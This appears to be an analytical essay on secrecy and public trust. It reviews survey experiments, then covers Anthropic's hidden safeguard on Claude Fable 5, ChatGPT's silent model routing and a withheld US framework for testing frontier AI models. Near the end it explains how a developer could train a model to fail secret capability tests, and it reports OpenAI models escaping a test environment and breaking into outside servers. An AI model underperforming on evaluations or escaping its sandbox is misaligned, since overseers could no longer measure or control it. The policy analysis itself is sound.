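Myrick's *Why So Secretive?* compares how much people mind secrecy with how much they care about results. In November 2018 she ran three online experiments, each with about 1,000 American adults. Every participant read about two imagined crises, one involving a repressive dictator and the other a civil war that threatened to spread. The government informed the public about its intervention in one story and "kept the operation completely secret from the American public" in the other. Participants rated the government's actions from 1 (strong disapproval) to 7 (strong approval),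 then learned whether the operation had worked and rated them again.

In the first two experiments, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points before participants knew the outcome. Once they knew it, the penalty shrank to 0.16 points in the first experiment and 0.29 in the second. Success raised approval by about 1.2 points. In the third experiment, participants read that military experts had agreed secrecy would make no difference to the result, but the government had kept the secret anyway. This raised the penalty to 0.89 points before the outcome was known and 0.55 after.

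Average approval after participants learned the outcome, calculated from Myrick's regression results, was as follows:

| Operation | First experiment | Third experiment (secrecy had no military benefit) |
|---|---|---|
| Open and successful | 4.38 | 4.62 |
| Secret and successful | 4.18 | 3.98 |
| Open and unsuccessful | 3.18 | 3.29 |
| Secret and unsuccessful | 2.99 | 2.92 |

Even pointless secrecy about a success was more popular than openness about a failure. Myrick suspected that asking for a second rating right after revealing the outcome might have exaggerated the outcome's importance, so she repeated the first experiment with another 1,000 people and asked for only one rating, at the end. The effect of secrecy was even smaller this time.

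She also expected people to object more to secrecy when the government used troops or acted against the wishes of more than 80% of the public, but they did not. Before participants knew the outcome, public opposition lowered approval of an open operation by about 0.47 points and of a secret one by about 0.15, though the difference between the two drops could be due to chance.

Older polls seemed to show a strong dislike of covert action, but Myrick points out that people may have expected such operations to fail or to use nasty methods. One of these polls, from 2012, asked Americans how far the United States should go to stop Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, with answers rising from doing nothing through sanctions and covert action to military action. More people chose military action than covert action, which Myrick finds striking. But people who chose military action would probably accept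 covert action too, so the poll doesn't show that they preferred open force.

In all of Myrick's stories, no Americans died but many foreign civilians did. Nobody lied to Congress or broke the law, and no participant was among the victims. Her results therefore support the idea that success made the secrecy of the bomb and the codebreaking acceptable, but she did not test whether the lack of victims at home also mattered.

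### The reason for the secrecy

In a later experiment, reported in *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics*, Myrick varied the government's reason for negotiating in secret. People generally disliked the secrecy, but accepted it more readily when it protected sensitive information or made an agreement more likely. They accepted it less when the government wanted to avoid criticism at home. The Atomic Energy Commission gave much the same reason in 1947 for hiding its experiments on patients.

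In an experiment on trade negotiations, participants in a representative German panel supported a policy less when the negotiations had not been open. The experiment, described in *Wheeling and dealing behind closed doors*, was prompted by complaints about secret talks between the European Union and North America.

Officials can sometimes avoid this loss without opening the meeting. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?* (2014), de Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues studied decisions by representatives in a school that affect people's everyday lives. An earlier version, *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* (2011), reports that people accepted the procedure more readily when they could see the reasoning behind a decision, and that a careful explanation after a closed meeting could be enough. Opening the whole meeting was better than an explanation only if the representatives argued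 respectfully and rationally.

This finding supports Thompson's view that officials may keep some things secret if they say they are doing so and explain why. It would also have been useful to the health department panel that approved bird flu experiments without explanation. But participants in the study had no reason to suspect that the explanation was false, unlike people who have caught an agency in a lie.

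### Why bad news can outweigh good news

Slovic (1993), in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, asked 103 college students how 45 imagined news events would affect their trust in the managers of a nuclear power plant. The students rated each event as if it were the only one, from 1 for a very small effect to 7 for a very powerful one. Eiser and White (2006) reanalyzed his data in *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* and found that the average effect was 4.73 for bad events, which lowered trust, and 3.07 for good events, which raised it.

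Three of the five most damaging events involved deception: falsified records, a cover-up and an official who lied to the government. The other two were drunk employees and the lack of an adequate emergency plan. A serious accident that the managers brought under control did far less harm. Yet the students gave the plant almost no credit when there was no evidence that it was withholding information, probably because they expected honesty anyway.

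Kasperson (2011) noted in *Rebuilding Social Trust in the Management of Radioactive Waste* that the only good event with even a moderate effect on trust was the creation of an advisory board of local residents and environmentalists with legal authority to close the plant if they thought it unsafe. This kind of oversight is unusual because community members can stop the activity themselves.

Slovic concluded that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, but this seems to depend on what people already think. Eiser and White told participants that the same 12 events had happened either in the nuclear industry or in the pharmaceutical industry, which people viewed less negatively. Bad news again had the larger effect for nuclear power, but good news did for pharmaceuticals. In *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004) found that bad news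 counted for more among 396 people in Britain, but they asked about genetically modified food, which was unpopular there. Even true good news may therefore do little for an agency with a bad reputation.

In Slovic's data, a good policy such as careful staff training raised trust by 3.64 points, while a good event such as a successful emergency response raised it by 2.50. In Eiser and White's retest with 36 people, good and bad policies had almost equal effects on trust, whereas a bad event had nearly twice the effect of a good one. The sample is small, but the result suggests that an institution gains more trust by publishing a sound rule than by publicizing one occasion when it behaved well. Publishing a rule also usually reveals less operational detail.

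### Admitted and hidden mistakes

Eiser and White also asked 64 people about eight imagined events at a nuclear plant. The managers told the public what had happened in only half of them. On a scale from −3 to +3, openness raised trust by 0.22 points on average and secrecy lowered it by 0.80. Only one event badly damaged trust, a danger that the managers had missed and then concealed. Trust fell much less when they admitted ignoring signs of corrosion in a tank that then leaked poison into the environment.

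People even trusted the managers more than before if they mistakenly shut down the plant and warned local residents because of a false alarm. Eiser and White acknowledge that people might lose patience after several false alarms. In a related experiment, one doctor's mistake lowered trust in doctors in general, although by less than it lowered trust in that doctor.

The comparison between admitted and hidden mistakes is inexact because the stories differed in more than openness. The admitted false alarm was a faulty warning system, while the hidden one was a suspected fire. An ideal experiment would use the same accident in both stories and change only what the managers said about it.

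### Disclosure and trust in government

The evidence on whether more disclosure builds trust is mixed. Ripamonti (2024), in *Essays on Transparency and Trust in Government*, reviewed 46 studies published up to 2021 and excluded 19 of them. Those 19 had measured both transparency and trust by the same method, usually by asking the same people, without correcting for the bias this can cause. People who think well of government tend to call it both open and trustworthy, even if neither opinion influences the other. About 90% of the excluded studies had found that transparency raises trust. Among the remaining 27 studies, 10 found a positive effect, 8 mixed effects, 6 a negative effect and 3 none.

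*Can Sunlight Disperse Mistrust?* (2022), which combines 436 results from 49 studies, is more favorable to transparency, reporting a small positive average effect of 0.13 on trust. If this is a correlation, as is common in such reviews, transparency accounts for less than 2% of the variation in trust. The effect was weaker for openness about how officials make decisions. Averaging can't remove a bias that many of the studies share, so Ripamonti's objection may apply here too.

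Some experiments found that disclosure lowered trust. According to Ripamonti, Dutch citizens trusted a local council less after reading transcripts of its debates, and Swedes trusted their health service less after learning how it decides which patients get priority. De Fine Licht (2014), in *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, argues that openness helps less when a decision trades human life or well-being against something else. A hospital that explains why it will not pay for a treatment has to say that the treatment costs too much, which many people find offensive even if they would make the same choice. Safety agencies often face such decisions. However, two other Swedish experiments, one on traffic safety and one on culture and leisure, found no effect on trust.

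Revealing a failure can also lower trust simply because people learn about it. In a South Korean experiment that Ripamonti describes, trust did not change when people learned that a policy against identity theft had worked, but it fell when they learned that the policy had failed. This loss is due more to the failure than to its disclosure, and it is not inevitable. In a Dutch experiment, publishing air pollution results made a government body look more competent whether the results were good or bad.

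Disclosure may also divide the public. When researchers in Ireland gave people detailed information about how the government had handled the COVID-19 pandemic, trust rose among those who already trusted the government and fell among those who distrusted it. The average change in trust can therefore be close to zero even when trust rises in one large group and falls in another.

Even telling people that they have a right to information does not seem to raise their trust. *Latent transparency and trust in government* tested this by telling samples of American adults about the Freedom of Information Act. The hypothesis was that the possibility of access would reassure them, but trust stayed the same or fell slightly. *Transparency and trust*, which reports three Dutch experiments, calls transparency a "hygiene factor", meaning that it does not increase trust, but people who find it inadequate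 may trust the government less. Similarly, the students in Slovic's study gave a plant little credit for hiding nothing.

### How the findings fit together

The researchers asked about different things, so their results can all be true even though they seem to conflict. People respect secret information and forgive secrecy about a successful operation, yet they react badly to a cover-up at a power plant. Travers and colleagues asked whether a document was accurate, Myrick asked whether the government had acted well, and Slovic asked whether people would trust the managers in the future. Someone can admire a secret operation, think its secrecy was unnecessary and still trust the officials responsible.

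The stories also gave people different reasons to worry. A secret operation against a foreign dictator suggests that the government is hiding its plans from an enemy. A nuclear plant that falsifies its safety records deceives the people an accident would hurt. Those people also learn that they can't rely on the next set of records, whereas they learn little from a secret mission abroad about whether the government is lying about safety at home. Myrick's experiments on the reasons for secrecy support this explanation, because people minded secrecy more when it had no military benefit or served to avoid domestic criticism.

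There is less evidence on denial. None of these experiments compared an official who refused to comment with one who lied, while keeping the secret and the outcome the same. The polls after Snowden's disclosures did not separate the two either. Slovic's results suggest that lying damages trust, but they do not show how much of James Clapper's trouble came from his false answer to the Senate and how much from the phone records program itself.

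### What short stories leave out

Participants in experiments read a few sentences about a fictional government or company and answer within minutes. Real institutions have reputations, and their secrets tend to come out gradually while opponents, journalists and courts argue about what they mean. Myrick's participants learned the outcome moments after reading about the secrecy and could take both as facts, but after a real exposure, people may dispute for years whether the program worked.

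Real events can also change opinions less than imagined ones. Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people living about 16 kilometers from a nuclear plant shortly before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and again afterwards. Opposition to nuclear power had risen only modestly, and people's earlier attitudes still largely predicted their later ones. But distrust can also last. Residents near Hanford distrusted a health study decades after the government had hidden the plant's pollution. A survey taken minutes after a vignette cannot detect whether earlier attitudes or distrust will persist.

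The opinions of experts, judges and legislators can matter more than those of the general public. NIST lost the confidence of cryptographers, who are too few to noticeably affect the results of a national survey. A court ruling and a vote in Congress ended the NSA's authority to collect phone records in bulk. Exposure can therefore seriously harm an institution even if a survey of 1,000 adults finds only a small average drop in trust.

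### Disclosure and AI

In spring 2025, Gallup surveyed more than 3,000 American adults about AI with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group. About 72% wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety, and 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if this slowed development. These answers don't show whether people who want independent tests would accept testers keeping the test questions, or even the results, confidential.

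*The transparency dilemma* (Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann, 2025) comes closer to testing the choice between confessing and being caught, although it concerns users of AI, not companies that build it. It reports 13 experiments on how admitting to using AI for tasks such as grading, analysis and design affects trust in workers and organizations. Those who admitted it were trusted less than those who said nothing, even when disclosure was compulsory. But in the last experiment, those exposed by someone else were trusted even less than those who admitted it themselves.

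In terms of the rule V > q × (E − D), these people lost more trust through exposure (E) than through disclosure (D). The penalties may differ in size for AI developers. A professor who discloses grading with AI is admitting to what students may see as a shortcut, while a company that announces a safeguard is describing something most people want it to have. A company that reports a dangerous flaw in its own model is closer to the professor's position.

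## Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 and ChatGPT

A company can publicly disclose a safeguard without telling people when it affects them. Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude, did this when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It disclosed that it would weaken some of the model's answers, but it did not plan to tell users which ones. AI researchers protested within hours, and Anthropic made the safeguard visible within about two days. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had provoked a similar dispute in September 2025 by switching users to a different model when they wrote about their feelings.

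### What Anthropic hid

Fable 5 was a frontier model, meaning it was among the most capable at the time. Anthropic had previously offered models this powerful only to vetted organizations. For the public version it added classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for risky requests. Three kinds of request triggered a visible response, in which an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the user saw a notice. These were requests about cybersecurity, requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts at distillation, which means training another model on Claude's answers.

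A fourth safeguard covered the development of frontier large language models, the kind of AI that powers chatbots. It applied to work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a large model across many computers. Fable would still answer these requests, but less effectively. Anthropic described the safeguard in the system card, its report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards, which said the interventions would "not be visible to the user". The programmer Simon Willison preserved the original wording on his blog (Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*).

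Anthropic said it could alter the prompt before the model processed it, use "steering vectors" to push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction, or apply a small amount of extra training to a few of the model's parameters. It estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03% of traffic, mostly from fewer than 0.1% of organizations.

The launch announcement did not mention any of this. It listed the three visible safeguards as the areas the classifiers covered and promised that "users will be informed whenever this occurs," as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. That was true of those three safeguards, but a customer who read only the announcement would have assumed that Fable users were always notified.

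### A published rule with hidden decisions

Anthropic published the rule in its 319-page system card but hid each decision it made under the rule from the people affected.

Each decision was a shallow secret to users who had read the system card, because they knew that Anthropic might have weakened an answer but could not find out whether it had, and in practice a deep secret to those who had read only the announcement. The classifier's exact settings were operational detail that Anthropic had good reason to keep secret, but it could tell users that a safeguard had affected their requests without revealing those settings.

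Anthropic had published the clause about the safeguard itself, so critics drew attention to the safeguard but did not, strictly speaking, expose it. The disclosure probably spared the company a worse scandal, since one of the employees who built the safeguard might eventually have revealed it. However, Anthropic got little credit because it had put the clause where few customers would look.

### Why Anthropic restricted the model and hid the restriction

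Anthropic said it imposed the restriction because Fable might help other developers build dangerous models without adequate safeguards, although it admitted that it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models, but Anthropic also wanted to stop those who would ignore the ban.

Anthropic gave a different reason for hiding the restriction. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that visible safeguards "can be probed". Each notice shows a user that the classifier has caught a request, and after enough notices a determined user can work out roughly where its limits are. To keep catching that user's requests, the developer has to set wider limits, which also catch more innocent ones. A hidden safeguard gives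 no such signal, so the developer can aim it more narrowly. Anthropic added that making a visible safeguard robust takes time and that it had wanted to release Fable quickly.

This is a reasonable argument, but it applies at least as strongly to cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic had made its safeguards against those visible. The difference seems to be that it had spent months preparing them. Hiding the fourth safeguard therefore let Anthropic launch earlier with fewer false alarms, but it didn't provide any protection that required secrecy. Publishing the rule also warned the targeted developers that Fable might deliberately give them poor help, although they would still have had trouble telling which answers were affected.

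### What the critics objected to

Users can report false alarms when a safeguard is visible. A biologist who sees Fable hand her question about a blood test to an older model can complain, and the developer can correct the classifier. If the safeguard is hidden, she doesn't know there is anything to report, and the developer loses information it needs to make the safeguard more accurate. Outsiders also can't check an estimate such as 0.03%, or notice if the safeguard starts to affect more people.

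A hidden safeguard can also make users suspect answers it never touched. Anthropic expected its hidden safeguard to affect 0.03% of requests. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought that if users worried about 3% of their requests as a result, this would be far worse than a visible safeguard that caught 0.3%, because with a visible one they would at least know which answers came from Opus 4.8, which was still a good model. The 3% and 0.3% figures were hypothetical, but many people on social media did insist that the true rate must be well above 0.03%.

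He also made the best point in Anthropic's defense, that every AI company shapes some of its models' answers in ways users can't see. Companies train models to avoid violent or sexual material, for example, and seldom know everything this training suppresses. But ordinary training changes the model for everyone, so independent testers can measure the result. Anthropic's safeguard changed Fable only for certain requests, so a tester's results might not apply to a researcher whose request triggered it.

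This was a particular problem for AI safety researchers, because they often train and modify language models. If Fable wrote poor code for an experiment, they could not tell whether the idea was bad, the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had intervened. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds openly available models and writes the *Interconnects* newsletter, said he could not trust Fable for work in his own field. Anthropic had promised that the safeguard would not affect most AI work, but no one outside the company could tell which work counted as frontier development.

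The safety reason also overlapped with a commercial one. Weakening Fable's help with frontier models would hinder Anthropic's competitors, and the company had filed confidentially to go public just over a week before the launch. Jeremy Howard, head of the nonprofit research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic still let its own staff use its best model for frontier research. He argued that if the aim was to slow AI down, the leading company should have restricted itself and let everyone else use the model.

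As thezvi noted, Anthropic may have had both motives, and wanting to protect a product from rivals is legitimate. Lambert agreed that the company was entitled to guard its lead, but objected that it had presented the restriction as a safety measure while handling it differently from its other safety measures. He would have found its safety argument easier to believe if it had openly sent these requests to Opus 4.8 from the start.

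### Damage to the case for AI safety

Dean Ball, a policy researcher and former White House adviser on AI, thought the damage went beyond Anthropic. He wrote that the company's "secret sabotage" had greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was "hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs" (reported in Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

The process Ball described is plausible, though he was writing within a day of the launch and had no data on what people thought. Much of the evidence that advanced AI is dangerous comes from companies' tests of their own models, which outsiders often can't repeat. If a company cites safety for a decision that may have been about competition, people have reason to doubt its other warnings, just as they doubted the Atomic Energy Commission's secrecy labels after learning that it had used some to avoid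 lawsuits. People who campaign for AI safety would then be distrusted too, even though they had no part in Anthropic's decision.

According to thezvi, Ball also thought the affair was reviving the coalition that had opposed SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But he later credited Anthropic with correcting the mistake quickly, and he considered its other safeguards crude but basically necessary.

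Earlier in 2026, according to Goldman, developers had complained that Anthropic quietly changed its programming tool, Claude Code, in ways that made it perform worse. People who remembered this had less reason to believe that a hidden safeguard would stay as narrow as the company promised.

### The reversal and the price of visibility

On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told reporters that it would make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, and apologized. The next day the company revised the system card. Anthropic's apps now send flagged requests to an Opus model and show the user which model answered. Software that connects directly to Claude receives a refusal with a reason, unless the developer has arranged for another model to take over.

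Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists these changes with dates, but the revised section on the safeguard no longer includes the old wording or an estimate of the traffic affected. The part on the model's possible welfare still describes the safeguard's first version. It reports that early prototypes caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning and signs of distress, which Anthropic says were no higher than normal in the version it launched.

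Anthropic kept the restriction itself and gave a further reason for it. The company said it did not want foreign adversaries to use Claude to improve their AI chips and erode the American lead (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). The reason is serious, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had given it at launch.

The reversal helps separate anger at the concealment from anger at the policy. Howard's complaint about unequal access applied equally to the visible safeguard, and Willison still wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely. Lambert's complaint was largely about concealment, and he praised the company for reversing its decision.

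Anthropic warned that users could probe the classifiers now that the safeguard was visible, so it would have to flag more harmless requests while it improved them. It has not said how many more, so outsiders cannot compare these false alarms with the harm done by hiding the safeguard. The visible safeguards together were already intrusive. At launch, Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch to Opus.

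Anthropic has since reduced false alarms in other areas. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut switches on biology questions by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms about cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, although the classifiers still block some harmless work. Neither report's result covers frontier development, but both suggest that some of the drawbacks of visible safeguards are temporary.

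### ChatGPT's safety routing

OpenAI had announced its change in advance. *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (September 2, 2025) said that OpenAI would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of "acute distress", to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Reasoning models take longer to work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI's tests had shown that they followed safety guidelines more consistently.

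Later that month, users found that ChatGPT was switching models without telling them, and for much milder reasons. The Decoder, a technology news site, described one user's technical review, which found that harmless emotional or personal messages and questions about the chatbot's personality or awareness often went to a stricter model labeled "gpt-5-chat-safety". Another model seemed to handle messages that might concern something illegal. Some users felt patronized and complained that OpenAI was blurring the line between protecting children and restricting adults. Many were attached to an older model, GPT-4o, and had disliked its replacement, GPT-5, for seeming cold.

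Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, responded in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025). He said that OpenAI was testing a new routing system that switched models for one message at a time, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if a user asked. He said the system covered "sensitive and emotional topics", which is much broader than acute distress.

OpenAI had therefore announced a rule and then applied a wider one. Its individual decisions were less secret than Anthropic's because users could ask which model was answering. But users would think to ask only if they suspected a switch, and a person in distress is unlikely to check. Turley's statement gave no reason for omitting a notice. A message saying that the system had detected distress might have upset some people, but a small label with the model's name probably would not have.

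OpenAI adjusted the system but kept it. In early October it began sending sensitive messages to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, and still named the model only when users asked, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Routes Sensitive Chats to GPT-5 Instant for More Supportive Responses*. Later that month, OpenAI reported in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers from its updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o in difficult mental health conversations. That finding is a good argument for switching someone in crisis, but it doesn't show how often the router switched people who were fine.

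OpenAI conceded in a footnote that it had to tolerate some false alarms to catch rare emergencies. It estimated that about 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose a detector catches 90% of those messages and wrongly flags only 1% of the rest. Out of a million messages, 100 show such signs, and the detector catches 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 9,999 others, so more than 99% of its alarms are false. These error rates are invented, but even a good detector can annoy many people when the danger is rare.

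The two companies may have responded differently because OpenAI had evidence that the switch gave vulnerable people better answers, while Anthropic was deliberately making its answers worse. Anthropic's critics also included prominent researchers and policy experts whose good opinion it needed.

### Evidence of lasting effects

No published survey or usage data appear to show that either episode had a lasting effect on trust. The Fable case might have been a useful natural experiment, since the restriction was first hidden and then visible while the model stayed the same. But Anthropic suspended access to Fable on June 12 after a US export-control directive, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archived guide to the system card. The suspension came one day after the revision, so any drop in use that month would reveal little about trust. Fable was available again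 by August.

The remaining evidence is what commentators wrote at the time, and they disagreed. On June 11 Lambert added a note to his article saying the correction "does not fully address the trust that has been broken." thezvi considered the matter mostly settled, though he expected some critics to stay angry. Both follow AI companies closely, so their reactions may not resemble those of ordinary customers, many of whom probably never heard of the safeguard.

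The ChatGPT case has the same problem. The complaints came from people who noticed the switching, and nobody has published a count of those who were switched without noticing.

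## The unpublished US framework for testing frontier AI models

The White House has not published its rules for testing frontier AI models before release, whereas Anthropic did publish the rule behind Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguard, though few users would have read it. The White House finished its rules in August 2026, showed them to selected companies, and in October refused to give any of them to a nonprofit that had sued for them. The framework is a shallow secret, since its existence, title and length are public. Little of its content has leaked, so its legitimacy costs so far come from keeping the secret rather than from exposure.

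### What the executive order created

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026. The order gave officials 60 days to create a benchmark and a framework (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models, such as how well they can break into computers. A model that reaches a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides this after consulting other officials, who may share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order is unclear on whether the threshold is also classified, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that it is.

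Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as covered, give federal agencies access to the model, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The order neither classifies the framework nor requires officials to publish it.

News reports usually said the government would have access for up to 30 days before public release. In the order, the 30 days come before the developer releases the model to other trusted partners. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days, because those partners may get access first.

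Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any licensing requirement. The White House wrote in a post quoted by PBS, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models." But the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) warned clients that the arrangement "could harden into de facto compliance expectations".

Two episodes soon gave companies a reason to volunteer. On June 12, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive covering two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply. The directive led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5. According to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), the government had never before used that authority to control access to an AI model. The department lifted the controls on June 30. OpenAI then worked closely with officials before releasing GPT-5.6 in July, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release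 AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

### The testing center's publications

The government already had a testing unit that published results. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as those built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted to hijack them. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

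On June 9 *The Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they carried out the new order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the story. The reported reason was concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman neither confirmed nor denied the instruction, telling the *Journal* only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

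Members of both parties took the report seriously. Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, supported the NSA's role but asked officials to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). He argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe products. In August, Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, asked the Commerce Department to justify the pause and explain why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements.

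Despite the pause, in July CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during their tests. But Khanna complained that CAISI no longer published findings on Chinese models' propaganda, which the administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to study. This pattern is odd if the aim was to keep dangerous information from attackers, because they would learn more from a report on weak cyber safeguards than from one on propaganda. CAISI may have published no propaganda findings because it did not run the tests.

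### From a private draft to a lawsuit

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework before the deadline and reportedly submitted joint edits, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was complete but would not describe it. An official told Axios that the White House did not have to "broadcast" a document just because it was unclassified.

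The next day, officials went over the framework with staff from companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would receive the details. American allies did not know whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the decision not to publish "baffling".

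On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations wrote to Trump asking him to release the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter. The signatories included the conservative Americans for Prosperity and R Street Institute, and the Center for American Progress and Public Citizen on the left.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the records from four federal agencies under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. By mid-September, one of the four, the White House science office, had released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out. The pages showed little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the chief technology officer, Ethan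 Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the framework's text, documents identifying the trusted partners, the legal authority for the program, and the terms on which AI companies take part in GOLD EAGLE, a software-flaw clearinghouse that Trump's order also created. On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director, answering for all four agencies, refused to release anything. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that it refused despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy.

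The government did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) gives the fullest description of this index, which lists 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework itself, a seven-page document dated July 31. Another 28 are messages telling AI labs which trusted partners could use a model before its release. The last is a draft executive order from May.

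The indexed messages about trusted partners begin on June 25, so officials were approving early access five weeks before the date on the framework. The only record the government identified about its legal authority is the draft executive order. No record in the index is described as terms for joining GOLD EAGLE. By November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the refusal.

### The government's reasons

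The White House gave no reason in August for keeping the framework private, but in October it told Protect Democracy that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". It also cited a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of companies' business information, and the privacy of presidential and legal advice.

The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, but the official who spoke to Axios in August had implied that the framework was unclassified. An agency may classify a document after someone requests it, but only under a senior official's direction. The 2015 law protects information that companies share about cyber threats, and it is not obvious why the law would cover rules the government wrote.

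The exemption for internal deliberation fits the draft executive order better than the finished framework. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that agencies cannot use this exemption to withhold their "working law", the policies they apply. Donohue similarly argues that advice stops being deliberation once officials act on it. Officials had also shown the framework to private companies, so it was no longer purely internal. A claim of presidential privilege might do better in court, but it would not show that publication is dangerous.

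The government's best argument is for withholding the names of the trusted partners, which it told Protect Democracy it had derived from confidential customer lists that companies submitted. Publishing the names would show rivals who those companies' customers are, and could show hackers which organizations hold an unreleased model that is good at finding security flaws. These reasons don't apply to the criteria for choosing the partners.

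Another possibility is that the framework does not yet contain much to hide. Officials had two months to write it, it is only seven pages long, and people at the August meeting discussed holding another event about it. It may do little more than repeat the order and add standard confidentiality terms. Officials might then prefer not to publish it because they expect it to change or because it would look thin. Even a short document can contain a sensitive passage, such as how agencies will store an unreleased model. But if the rest is routine, keeping it secret protects almost nothing, and publishing it would at most cause the White House some embarrassment.

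### Three layers of a testing regime

A government that tests AI models must decide separately whether to publish the test questions, the threshold for review, and the rules and duties of the parties. The dispute is mostly about the rules. In its complaint, Protect Democracy accepted that the benchmark and threshold are classified, and it did not ask for them. The coalition also conceded that the government might have good reasons to withhold parts of the framework.

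Test questions are operational detail, and the argument for hiding them is strong. A developer that wants to avoid review wants its model to score low on tests of dangerous abilities. If the developer knows the questions, it can train the model to fail them while leaving most of the model's hacking ability intact. Some questions may also contain working methods for breaking into real systems, which would help attackers directly.

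But outsiders cannot judge a test they know nothing about, and they have some reason to doubt it. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, points out that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies responsible for the benchmark, has lost a third of its staff. NIST has also lost cryptographers' trust in the past by relying on the NSA's secret expertise. Officials could address some of these doubts by publishing how many tasks the benchmark has, which skills it covers and how they checked that it measures real ability. They could also release old questions after replacing them.

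Protect Democracy illustrates what researchers are missing with an incident from July, when OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI and outside evaluators published detailed reports about six weeks later, but researchers working to prevent a repeat do not know whether the government tests for this kind of behavior. Officials could tell them without revealing any of the test questions.

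The threshold is a harder case because a developer that knows it might keep a model just below it, and a foreign government might learn what level of hacking ability worries the NSA. However, the developers best placed to exploit this knowledge are those building the most capable models, and officials may share the assessments with them anyway. The number is also of limited use without the test, since a developer told that the limit is 60% on a secret exam still doesn't know how to score 59%. Even if the number is secret, a developer that submits several versions of a model can learn roughly where the limit is from the government's answers.

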